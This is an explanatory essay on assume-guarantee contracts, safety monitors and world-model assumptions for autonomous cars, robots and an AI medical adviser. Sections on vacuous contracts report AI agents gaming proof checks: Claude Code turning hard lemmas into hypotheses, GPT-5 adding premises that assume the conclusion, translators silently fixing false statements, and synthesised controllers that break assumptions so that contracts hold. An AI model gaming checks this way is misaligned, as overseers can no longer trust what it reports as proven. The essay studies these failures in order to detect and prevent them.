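An average over all scenes doesn't show whether a system is safe at this moment. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, therefore use monitors that estimate the probability that each assumption holds during the current run. They first calibrate each monitor on recorded data, so that an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where its monitor reports 80%. They then combine the monitors' outputs into one estimate. If safety requires both of two assumptions, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply their probabilities.

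They tested this on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. The first is a car whose engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so it has to gain speed by rolling back and forth. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The second is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. For both systems, one assumption is that the vehicle is in a state from which the proof guarantees safety, and the other is that it moves as the model describes. The underwater vehicle's steering fin got stuck in about a third of the runs, which violated the second assumption.

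The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a monitor gives a higher value to a safe case than to an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The calibration error is the average difference between the reported probability and the frequency of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Car: ranking score | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
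|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state (car) or current state (vehicle) only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Motion model only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

Combining the monitors helped clearly with the car and a little with the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression needs data recorded from both monitors at the same time, whereas multiplying the monitors' outputs allows separate teams to build and calibrate them. Monitoring assumptions predicted safety partly because a violation usually led to failure. When at least one assumption was false, the car was safe only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%.

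But an average calibration error can hide dangerous overconfidence. When the researchers grouped the product's predictions by reported confidence, the worst group for each system was about 18 percentage points too optimistic. Calibrating the monitors more cautiously removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle, but raised the average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31. It made almost no difference for the car, where one monitor became more overconfident in its predictions above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning and not as the final check on safety, which seems right given these errors.

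### Common causes

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If a common cause makes assumptions fail together, multiplying underestimates the system's reliability when it needs all of its assumptions to hold, and overestimates it when it needs only one.

Suppose it rains heavily 2% of the time. In heavy rain, the car's distance sensor is inaccurate half the time and the road lacks grip half the time, and neither problem occurs in other weather. Each assumption then holds 99% of the time. If the two problems are otherwise unrelated, the results are:

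| | If the failures were independent | With rain as the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 98.01% | 98.5% |
| Both assumptions fail | 0.01% | 0.5% |

If the car needs both assumptions to hold, treating them as independent slightly underestimates its safety. But if the main controller relies on the sensor and the backup relies on the grip, the car is in danger when both fail, which happens 50 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

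This also helps to reconcile two remarks. Bensalem and colleagues argue that if several safety layers use the same language model and tend to fail together, the calculated bounds are valid but too pessimistic. That is true of their system because it needs every layer to work. Ruchkin and colleagues call the independence assumption conservative unless the assumptions share a cause. Their exception applies to redundant sensors, where only one has to work. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise multiply the failure rates of redundant components only if the failures are independent.

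A correct average probability may be of little use on a particular day. In the example, both assumptions hold 98.5% of the time overall but only 25% of the time in heavy rain, and an operator deciding whether to drive in a storm needs the 25% figure.

### Where the probabilities come from

Most estimates come from tests and are valid only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but with only about 63% confidence if failures occur at random and at a constant rate. Three million miles without an intervention would raise the confidence to 95%. But human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the estimate would then no longer apply, however many miles it was based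 on.

Language-model agents are harder still to measure. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so a thousand steps from one run are not a thousand independent tests. Some statistical methods allow for this dependence, but nobody has yet extended them to a chain of different safety layers. Each layer's estimate also has a margin of error, and the margins add up when engineers combine the layers. If the developer replaces the language model, they have to measure all the probabilities again, even though the contracts can stay the same.

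A contract can sometimes cover small violations of an assumption without giving them a probability. Bensalem and colleagues propose *robust contracts*, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportionate amount. In the car example, a lead car that brakes at 8.5 m/s² instead of 8 stops in about 1.5 m less. A follower that kept the 56.5 m gap could hit it, but at no more than about 3.4 m/s (12 km/h). The designers could add this weaker guarantee to the contract without knowing how often lead cars brake that hard. This works because braking is measured as a number, which makes it clear what counts as a small violation. A language model's plans have no such measure yet, and changing one word of an instruction may change nothing or reverse its meaning.

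## Contracts that are met emptily or by breaking their own assumptions

The statement "A implies G" is true whenever A is false, even if G is also false. This is how an emergency brake that failed at half of all obstacles could still satisfy its contract in 95% of runs. A component can even satisfy its contract in every run without ever delivering what it guarantees. This can happen because the assumption is impossible, because it never holds where people use the component, or because the component's own actions make it false.

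### Assumptions that cannot be true

If the assumptions of a theorem contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and a proof checker will accept it. A small translation error can introduce such a contradiction. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found an example in the output of Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematical statements into Lean. They took a reasoning step with the premise 3ˣ = 5, changed the correct value 45 in it to 51, and gave the altered step to Kimina. Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became a theorem. When Kimina translated the correct version, it declared x to be a real number, and x ≈ 1.465 satisfies the premise.

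Cornish and colleagues measured how often translators turn false steps into true ones. They took 12,784 correct steps and had a language model change each one slightly to make it false. They gave both versions to eight translation systems, and another program tried to prove or refute every translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had "silently corrected" the error. All four models trained specially for translation did this often, and Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, did it most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less. The researchers suspect a side effect of training, since developers train the specialised models to produce statements that Lean can prove.

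These results cover silent corrections of every kind, and impossible premises may account for only a small part of them, since a translator can also simply put the right number back. But impossible premises have also turned up in Lean benchmarks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an audit of these benchmarks found hundreds of defects, including statements that are true only because their conditions can never be met.

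Checking for this failure takes little effort. An engineer asks for one concrete example that satisfies all the assumptions, or has a prover try to derive a contradiction from them. Sometimes neither attempt succeeds, and the question stays open. The check also can't detect theorems that are empty for other reasons. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem in analysis that says a function has a highest point under certain conditions, meaning that some x is at least as high as every y. If a translator swaps the order, the statement becomes "for every y, some x is at least as high". This is trivially true because x can be y itself, even though the conditions can be satisfied.

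### Assumptions that never hold in use

Suppose the contract for a car that follows another assumes that the lead car drives at a constant 20 m/s and never brakes. A car on a test track can do that, so the assumption passes the check above. A follower with no brakes satisfies this contract if it drives at the same speed. In traffic, lead cars do brake, which violates the assumption, so the contract guarantees nothing about the follower there.

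*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) reports a similar fault in software. AI agents had written and verified the algorithms of a standard textbook, including Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The agents had proved a lemma stating that the result has the lowest total weight, but its precondition was too strong for the lemma to be useful. The fault showed up when agents wrote a small test with three points and links of weights 1, 2 and 3. They could not prove, from the specification alone, that the program returns the links of weights 1 and 2. The proof succeeded after several rounds of repairs.

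Tests of this kind revealed gaps in the specifications of 8 of the 52 algorithms. Most of the gaps were guarantees that were too weak, rather than assumptions that were too strong. The specification for adding an entry to a hash table, for instance, allowed the program to refuse every entry even when the table had space. The tests are short enough for a person to read, but they can miss gaps, and an agent that knows the tests could write a specification that fits only them. Swamy and Lahiri have not seen an agent do this, but they suggest hiding the tests from the agent that writes the specification.

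For a car or a robot, the corresponding check is to record how often the assumption holds in use. This requires a monitor and enough operating time to be representative. A low figure doesn't show why the assumption failed, and the component itself may be the cause.

### A robot that blocks a door

A robot has to keep a corridor clear of parcels. It can take them out only through a swing door, which a person pushes open from the other side. In each round, the person first pushes the door or leaves it alone, and then the robot moves. The door swings shut after each round, and it can't open while the robot is standing against it. The contract is:

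- **Assumption:** the door keeps opening, which means that it opens infinitely often.
- **Guarantee:** the corridor keeps getting cleared, which means that it is empty infinitely often.

The table compares three strategies when the person pushes the door regularly.

| What the robot does | Door keeps opening | Corridor keeps getting cleared | A implies G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits beside the door and takes parcels out when it opens | Yes | Yes | True |
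| Stands aside and ignores the parcels | Yes | No | False |
| Stands against the door for ever | No | No | True |

The robot that blocks the door satisfies the contract as fully as the one that does the work. It does so however uncooperative the person is, because after that one move nothing the person does can affect whether the contract is satisfied.

In automatic synthesis, a tool builds a controller directly from its specification. The tool treats the environment as an opponent and searches for a strategy that makes "A implies G" true on every trace. From the position against the door, the robot can make A false for ever, so the tool counts that position as won. The robot can reach it in one move, so the starting position is won too. The calculation does not favour the strategy that clears the corridor over the one that moves against the door.

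An optimiser that learns by trial and error may favour blocking. Suppose a robot that does the work succeeds in 95% of test runs and drops a parcel in the rest. It scores 0.95 on the implication, while the robot that blocks the door scores 1. A component can raise this score by becoming more reliable or by making A less likely to hold, and the second is often easier for a component that can influence its surroundings.

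Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. Their example is a maze of three columns and two rows, where walls allow movement between the rows only in the middle column. One robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and it may assume that a second robot keeps visiting the other two. The sensible strategy is to wait until the second robot has passed and then go through. In the strategy that the synthesis tool slugs found, the first robot instead drives to the lower left corner as soon as the second has moved to the upper row, and stays there forever. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to visit its own corners. If the second robot hesitates at the start, the first one parks in the middle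 instead.

### What else a component should do

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this with a coach who promises the owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can work hard at winning, or can injure a player in the last few minutes. They propose four goals for a component, of which the implication captures only the first:

- **Be correct.** Fulfil the guarantee if the environment fulfils the assumption.
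- **Don't be lazy.** Fulfil the guarantee as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumption is false. An air traffic system designed for up to 100 planes shouldn't stop serving all of them when the 101st arrives.
- **Never give up.** If the environment could prevent success, try anyway, because it may not. The same system could perhaps handle well over 100 planes if they don't all declare an emergency at once.
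- **Cooperate.** Where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumption.

One way to pursue these goals is to change the score. The implication gives 0 if A holds and G fails, and 1 in the other three cases. Bloem and colleagues describe a cooperative ranking that gives 1 if both hold, 0.75 if only G holds, 0.25 if only A holds, and 0 if neither does. These numbers are only a ranking, so only their order matters. Under this ranking, the robot that blocks the door drops from joint first place to last, below the one that ignores the parcels.

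Under this ranking, a failure that the contract forbids scores higher than an outcome that it allows, so a good score no longer means that the component is correct. Designers would have to require the implication first and use the ranking only to choose among the strategies that satisfy it. Bloem and colleagues reviewed the methods available in 2014 and concluded that each fell short of at least one of the four goals.

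### Requiring the guarantee until the assumption breaks

Another remedy is to hold the component to its guarantee until the environment has broken the assumption. Abadi and Lamport's rule does this by requiring a guarantee to last at least one step longer than its assumption. Bloem and colleagues explain that the usual synthesis method for GR(1), the restricted temporal logic that slugs also uses, similarly requires the component to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions.

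For example, a server might have to answer every request in the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that no client repeats a request before getting an answer. Under the plain implication, the server can satisfy this contract by never answering. After the first request, the clients can either ask again, which breaks the assumption about repeats, or stay silent forever, which breaks the assumption that requests keep coming. Under the stricter reading, the server violates the contract because its answer is missing one step after the first request, when the clients have not yet broken either assumption.

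But if the server only has to answer *eventually*, the trick works again, because the server has not broken its guarantee at any particular moment. The robot's guarantee also has no deadline, so the stricter reading doesn't stop the robot from blocking the door.

Adding deadlines, which made liveness assumptions easier to monitor, doesn't help here. Suppose the door must open at least once every 5 minutes, and the robot must clear each parcel within 10 minutes of its arrival. A robot that blocks the door from the start breaks the assumption after 5 minutes, so it no longer has to clear the corridor when its 10 minutes are up. The robot's deadline can't reasonably be shorter than the door's, since the robot may have to wait for the door, so the assumption can always break first. A monitor that assigns fault by the order of the violations would report a broken assumption, and an engineer would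 inspect the door instead of the robot.

### Assumptions that the environment can always meet

Designers can't tell from the order of events who caused the violation, so they can try to choose assumptions that the component is unable to break. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires this of every assumption. Bloem and colleagues describe how to check it by swapping the two roles and asking whether the environment has a strategy that fulfils the assumption whatever the component does. If it does, no component can win by breaking the assumption. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a related analysis that computes the positions from which a component can falsify a safety assumption.

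Bloem and colleagues call the condition rather strong. Neither "the door keeps opening" nor the assumption in the maze satisfies it. Many reasonable assumptions about an environment hold only if the component itself behaves well.

An engineer can often repair the assumption by writing that condition into it. The assumption about the door could become "whenever the doorway has been free for 5 minutes, the door opens during that time", which the person at the door can always fulfil. A robot that blocks the doorway now breaks its contract, because the doorway is never free, so the assumption is trivially true and the robot must still guarantee a clear corridor.

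This repair takes almost no computation, but someone has to foresee how the component might interfere. The robot could also damage the hinge or keep the person at the door busy. Listing all the ways to interfere gets harder as a component becomes more capable, and is hardest for AI systems that influence their surroundings over a long time.

A related rule forbids components from constraining their inputs. It divides the interface variables into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the component sets. The mathematical description of a component must then include a response to every possible sequence of inputs. Without this rule, a description M that contains no traces would satisfy any contract, because M ∩ A ⊆ G is true when M is empty.

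The rule is easy to apply to a program that receives its inputs over a wire it can't affect. With the robot, it depends on what the engineer calls an input. If the door's position is an input, the environment can open the door in the model at any time, even with a robot standing against it, so the model leaves out blocking that can still happen in the building. It is more accurate to make the person's push the input and let the door's position depend on both the push and the robot. The model then includes blocking, so a tool can find it, but another remedy is needed to exclude it.

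### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

Majumdar and colleagues leave the assumption as it is and restrict the component instead. At every moment, the environment must still be able to fulfil its liveness assumptions from there on. They call this property non-conflictingness. With pfx for the set of all finite beginnings of traces, the condition is:

pfx(M) = pfx(M ∩ A)

Every beginning that the component M can produce must also be the beginning of a complete trace on which A holds. This is stricter than requiring that A holds on some trace of M. For example, suppose a robot blocks the door only if the person leaves the door alone in the first round. If the person pushes at once and keeps pushing, A holds, so M ∩ A isn't empty. But if the person leaves the door alone in the first round and the robot blocks it, no continuation satisfies A, so the condition rules this robot out.

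The condition concerns what could still happen, so a single recorded run can't show whether a component meets it. If a door never opens, a log of its positions looks the same whether the robot was holding it shut or nobody was pushing. Designers also can't add the condition to the contract as another guarantee, because a guarantee is a set of traces. They have to build it into the synthesis algorithm or check it on the finished design.

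Majumdar and colleagues added it to slugs and compared the results on mazes of different sizes:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard method | Non-conflicting method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every strategy from the standard method blocked the other robot. The new method was about ten times slower and produced much larger strategies, although the worst-case amount of computation grows at the same rate for both. Most of the extra size comes from carrying out the task without blocking the other robot. When the second robot could jump over the first, so that blocking no longer worked, the standard method also produced a large strategy for the 3 × 20 maze, with 3,926 states compared with 6,000 for the new method.

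A more serious drawback is that the method assumes a very flexible environment. It ensures that the second robot has *some* way to reach its corners, but the robot may not be able to use it. If the second robot has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it goes to the upper right, the synthesised strategy can keep it from its charger. In the door example, a robot that left the doorway free for one second a day would meet the condition, because the person could in principle push at exactly that second. For some specifications, no non-conflicting strategy exists, and the designer has to change the contract.

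### AI agents that change the contract

An AI agent that writes its own proofs can also add assumptions to a theorem it can't prove. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), which describes a project in mathematical physics, calls this "hypothesis creep". When the coding agent Claude Code met a difficult lemma, it tended to make the lemma a hypothesis of the main theorem instead of proving it. The code still compiled, and the count of unfinished proofs stayed low. By early March, the theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which the agent should have derived. After a person repeatedly instructed the agent, 12 remained, all with a physical meaning.

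The same thing happens in larger projects. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined three projects in which agents translated textbooks into Lean. According to a language-model judge, 42% of the formal statements in their own project and 18% in another differed from the originals. The figure for the third was 25%, but there the judge compared nearly all the statements with descriptions the agent had written, not with the textbook. Two of the researchers rechecked ten of the statements judged different in their own project and agreed with the judge on eight. The most common fault was leaving out part of a statement, but added hypotheses also recurred. In one case, a theorem about matrices of any size became seven theorems for sizes 1 to 7. Lean accepted the weaker statements because each was true.

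Agents can also make the guarantee trivial. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used language models in *A benchmark for vericoding* to translate specifications between verification languages, and had to check for translations that replaced a complex guarantee with "true", which every program satisfies. In their main test, the models wrote only the code and the proof, which the researchers' software inserted into a file that already contained the specification.

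The obvious remedy is to fix the statement in advance, and *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) shows what that can and can't do. The study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. It found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the formal premises and the proof together. The models usually reported failure if they couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt nudged them towards a loose translation.

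In a second experiment, each model first wrote the formal premises and then had to prove the result without changing them. Nothing enforced this rule, and GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, typically after a failed attempt. Of the 105 additions that the researchers classified, 59 assumed the conclusion and 12 made the premises contradictory. A program found the additions by comparing the two versions of the premises. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start, which the comparison couldn't detect. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading "would make the theorem trivial" and then chose that reading.

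Newer models translate much more faithfully. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by the researchers' own agent, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 83% passed, and a review of the 54 rejected translations found real errors in only 4. However, the systems only had to translate statements, whereas Claude Code and GPT-5 added their hypotheses when they had to deliver a proof and were stuck.

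A project can therefore store the approved contract where the agent can't edit it, as Google DeepMind did for its proofs about Signal, and have a program compare every finished theorem with the contract. Sometimes the proof will need another assumption. The agent can then propose one, with an example that satisfies it, and a person can decide whether the assumption holds where the component will run and whether the component could break it.

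## Turning the boundary of a safety world model into testable assumptions

A program can find a hypothesis that an AI agent has added to a theorem by comparing two texts, but when engineers leave something out of a world model, there may be no text to compare. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include every effect that matters to the safety specification, but they don't expect a complete description of the world, and the right level of detail depends on the specification and the use. Engineers therefore have to decide what to leave out, and they can get it wrong, as the Ariane project did with the trajectory. They can't test an omission directly, but they can often state and test a condition under which it does no harm.

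### From omissions to assumptions

The work takes five steps:

1. Name the safety variables, the quantities that decide whether an outcome is safe.
2. List the AI's outputs, meaning every way in which it can act on its surroundings.
3. Trace how the outputs and the surroundings affect the safety variables, and mark where the model stops following each route. Whatever lies beyond that point is an omission.
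4. For each omission, state what must hold at the interface for it not to matter.
5. Attach a test, meaning an observation that would show the condition to be false, and decide who makes it and when.

For the car that follows another, the safety variable is the gap, and the outputs are commands to accelerate and brake. The other three steps might produce this table:

| Left out of the model | What must hold at the interface | Kind | Test |
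|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever makes the lead car slow down | The lead car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² | Input bound | Compare successive measurements of its speed |
| Traffic in the neighbouring lanes | The gap changes only as the two cars' speeds predict | Agreement | Compare the predicted gap with the measured one |
| The tyres and the road surface | The follower slows at least as hard as its controller commands | Agreement | Compare commanded and actual braking whenever it brakes |
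| Traffic behind the follower | The follower endangers people only by closing the gap ahead | No bypass | None at this interface |

An *input bound* limits what arrives at the interface. An *agreement assumption* requires the model's predictions to match the observations within a stated error. A *no-bypass assumption* rules out any influence on safety that doesn't pass through the interface.

Input bounds and agreement assumptions serve the same purpose. Let W be the set of traces that can occur at the interface when the AI runs in the real world, and T the set of traces that the world model allows. The engineers want:

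W ⊆ T

If every trace in W is also in T, any property the engineers have proved for all traces in T also holds for all traces in W, whatever the model omits. Observation can't prove this assumption, because W includes traces that haven't occurred yet, but a single recorded trace outside T refutes it. Harm that doesn't affect the interface variables doesn't appear in either set, so the engineers also need a no-bypass assumption.

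### Causes that nobody listed

The limit on the lead car's deceleration covers every cause of sharp slowing, including causes that nobody listed. Suppose the lead car hits a fallen tree and stops dead. The model contains no trees, but the tree affects the follower only through the lead car's movement. At the interface, the lead car's speed drops from 20 m/s to zero in a fraction of a second, which violates the limit of 8 m/s². A driver fainting onto the brake pedal or a wheel locking would also violate the limit if it slowed the car too sharply.

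The designers can also deal with all of these causes at once by having the follower keep a gap of 81.5 m at 72 km/h instead of 56.5 m. The follower is then safe behind a car that stops dead for any reason, so the designers don't need to know how often a cause such as a falling tree occurs.

If the designers keep the shorter gap, the follower could hit the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h), even if a monitor reports the violation immediately. The test is still useful, because recordings from many cars would show how often lead cars stop this abruptly. The designers need that figure to decide whether the longer gap is worth having.

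### Where predictions have been checked

ModelPlex's monitors check whether measured behavior agrees with the model. Like the water tank monitor, a monitor for the car can detect a mismatch even if nobody listed its cause. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, the model predicts that the gap stays the same. When a third car pulls in 20 m ahead, the measured gap falls from 56.5 m to 20 m in one step, which can't result from the speeds of the original two cars.

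Past agreement is evidence only for the kinds of situation in which someone has checked it. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. Its learned model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is fast and safe, but the shortcut is used by forklifts, which the robot has never encountered. A thousand safe trips along the corridor are not evidence that the shortcut is safe, so the verifier has to mark that route as uncertified.

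This problem gets worse when the agent chooses its own actions. A planner picks the route with the best predicted result, and a prediction can be the best because the model is too optimistic about that route, so the agent tends to go where the model is wrong.

Delgrange wants agents to treat the match between model and environment as a "continuously maintained contract". The agent would estimate its model's error separately for each part of the environment and update the estimates as it collects data. It would switch strategies only if the new one is better under every model that fits the data so far. This is a research proposal, and Delgrange acknowledges that existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't scale to large environments.

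### Influences that bypass the interface

Suppose the follower brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind hits the follower. The gap ahead was safe throughout, the lead car stayed within its limit, and the follower moved as predicted. The recorded trace would look the same if no car had been behind.

The designers can add the rear gap to the interface and assume a limit on how slowly the driver behind reacts. This replaces one omission with an input bound, but it doesn't show that the interface is now complete, because the driver behind could also distract a cyclist or delay an ambulance.

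A no-bypass assumption is falsifiable because one accident by an unlisted route would refute it, but no test at the interface can find such a route before the accident. The best substitute is probably an experiment in which engineers introduce the cars in randomly chosen towns and compare injuries there with injuries in other towns. This could reveal an influence even if nobody knew how it worked. However, it would detect only harms that someone counts, and only after people have suffered enough of them to stand out.

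Proving a claim about software can also require knowledge of systems outside it. A LessWrong comment about formal verification for AI safety compares two claims about a program. The first is that the program has no buffer overflows, which engineers can prove from its code. The second is that its innocent-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, which they could prove only with the code of every server the program might contact.

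Engineers can avoid part of this by allowing connections only to a few listed servers. Inspectors can then check cables and access permissions, as they would for the Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues' agent must act through. Engineers still need to model how the permitted requests affect the listed servers.

### A standard for assumptions about other road users

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the limit on the lead car's braking. The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard, IEEE 2846-2022, that does part of this job. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users, expressed as input bounds, that developers must consider when building safety models for automated cars.

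IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains the idea with a pedestrian beside the road, who could jump into it at any moment. Human drivers don't plan for that. They rely on experience to judge what is reasonably foreseeable, and an automated car needs that judgement expressed as a number.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that number. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 m from the car's path and would need T seconds to reach it. The car takes ρ seconds to react and brakes at a. Ignoring the car's length, it can always either stop in time or get past first if its speed v satisfies:

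v ≤ 2a(T − ρ)

With a = 4 m/s² and ρ = 1 second, a pedestrian who moves at no more than 1 m/s takes 3 seconds, so the car may drive at up to 16 m/s (58 km/h). If the assumed limit is 2 m/s, the pedestrian takes 1.5 seconds and the car has to slow to 4 m/s (14 km/h). If the pedestrian could jump into the road at once, the car could never pass.

Choosing the values is therefore the main task. A companion recommended practice (IEEE, 2024) covers how to choose them for a given scenario and update them as the scenario develops, for instance when the pedestrian turns towards the road. It also describes how to validate the values by analysing how the safety model behaves with them. If the model slows the car to walking pace beside every pavement, the values are probably wrong. *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) collects research, regulations and standards on how road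 users move, which developers can use as evidence for their choices. It warns that a car can't rely on other people obeying traffic rules.

"Reasonably foreseeable" describes what society expects of a driver, and some pedestrians will exceed any practical limit. IEEE also states that following the recommended practice doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system. But regulators and competitors can challenge a missing entry in a shared list, which they can't do with a private one.

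### Assumptions that the system itself can monitor

A committee can list the assumptions for well-known driving scenarios. For less familiar surroundings, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose introspective environment modelling. They start from the difference between AI systems and the usual successes of formal verification, such as device drivers. A device driver has a well-defined interface, so engineers can let its environment do anything that a few constraints permit. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables. If engineers let the car's surroundings do anything, the verifier reports so many impossible accidents that its results are useless.

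Seshia and colleagues therefore start from the system and look for assumptions that are sufficient for its safety specification and that it can check efficiently at runtime. If a person supervises the system, the assumptions should also be easy to explain, so that the person can understand why the system may be unable to stay safe. Ideally the assumptions would be the weakest sufficient ones, but the designers may have to accept stronger assumptions to make them observable. TaxiNet's researchers later faced the same trade-off with the aircraft's true position.

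In the car example, suppose the lead car stops dead only if it hits something. The follower could then keep a gap of 56.5 m whenever the road in front of the lead car is clear, and 81.5 m otherwise. Behind a lorry, though, the follower can't see whether the road is clear. It can instead monitor whether the road is both visible and clear. The follower then keeps the longer gap behind every lorry, usually without need, and can display "View blocked" to explain why.

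According to Seshia and colleagues, such assumptions are easier to extract while engineers are still designing the controller, and as of 2017 they had extracted them only in simple cases. They also want developers to keep collecting data about the environment. For example, they had used driving simulators to build models of how people drive. Such data can correct an input bound or a prediction. The extraction method helps less with a variable missing from the interface, since it derives assumptions from the variables the designers chose to track.

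### An AI that advises people

Suppose an AI gives written answers to adults' questions about paracetamol, a common painkiller. The safety variable is the amount a person takes in a day, which should not exceed 4 g. Engineers could use a simple filter to ensure that the amount the person reports having taken plus the amount the AI recommends never exceeds 4 g. This property concerns only the AI's inputs and outputs, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can verify such a property without a world model. They need a world model to predict what happens to the person afterwards.

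| Left out of the model | What must hold at the interface | Kind | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other medicines in the house | They add no paracetamol beyond what the person reported | Input bound | Ask a sample of users to check the packets |
| How people act on the answer | Nobody takes more than the recommended dose | Agreement | Contact a sample of users the next day |
| Everything else the answer may lead people to do | The answer affects health only through the dose | No bypass | None at this interface |

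Suppose someone reports no other medicine, follows the advice to take 1 g four times a day, and also drinks two sachets of a cold remedy that each contain 1 g. The total is 6 g even though the filter worked, because the input bound was false.

**Variables that nobody observes.** The car also has hidden variables, such as the lead driver's intentions, but only the lead car's braking matters, and a sensor can measure that. The adviser has no sensor to detect a cold remedy that the user didn't report. Its designers could allow for 2 g of unreported paracetamol by never recommending more than 2 g a day. Like the longer gap, this margin covers causes nobody listed, but it gives too little pain relief to everyone who reported correctly. If the designers rely on sampling instead, finding no violations among about 3,000 users would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand break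 the assumption. That could still be nearly 1,000 people in a million, and the estimate depends on a representative sample and honest answers.

Some effects appear only after harm has occurred. On the road, the gap becomes too short before the cars touch, which gives a warning, though sometimes too late. Liver damage from an overdose can take days to become obvious. If the adviser gives the same bad answer to 10,000 people a day and the first report arrives after three days, 30,000 people have already received it. The designers can gain time by monitoring something earlier in the chain, such as by asking users the next day how many tablets they took instead of waiting for hospital reports.

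**The AI's influence on its surroundings.** A car that leaves a gap of 81.5 m invites other drivers to pull into it, so weakening one assumption may make another fail more often. Similarly, people who have had good answers from the adviser for a year may stop reading packets, which would make the amounts they report less reliable. Tests from the first month wouldn't reveal this, so the designers have to repeat them. It is hard to rewrite this assumption so that the adviser can't break it, as with the robot at the door, because nobody can list all the ways advice changes people's habits.

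The no-bypass assumption in the last row is almost certainly false. Someone whose pain subsides may put off seeing a doctor about its cause, or may pass the advice on to the parent of a small child.

### Whether the models can be had

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to make its beliefs about the world explicit. Because those beliefs may hold only part of the time, they also want the model to record where each part applies, and they want people or programs to be able to audit or monitor it during operation. This works well for the car, where the limit on the lead car's braking is explicit and a monitor can check it. For the adviser, the model can state that people report all their medicines, but a monitor can't observe whether they do.

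The main objection is that nobody can build the models. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no automated car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but only against faults in the code. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

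Models of living things are further off. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, similarly criticises proposals that would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson's hardest case is a chatbot whose answers might misinform people. The recipient could post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to anyone, so the modeller doesn't know whose minds to include in the model. Even a true statement can mislead when someone takes it out of context.

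Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable, and they name "never give harmful advice" as a specification that would need a very detailed world model. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and verifying that the system is safe under every behaviour in the set, without predicting which will occur. They also expect engineers to combine rigorous models of sensors with weaker models of society.

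This answers Dickson in the case of the car. The following car doesn't need a model of the lead driver's mind, because the set "brakes at up to 8 m/s²" includes careful, drunk and distracted drivers. The designers can choose a set wide enough to be realistic because the following car can stay safe against every behavior in the set by keeping its distance.

The adviser has no such action. If the set of behaviours includes everything a person might do with an answer, such as swallowing the whole packet, no useful answer is safe. The designers therefore have to exclude some behaviours, and each exclusion is an assumption about people that they have to test.

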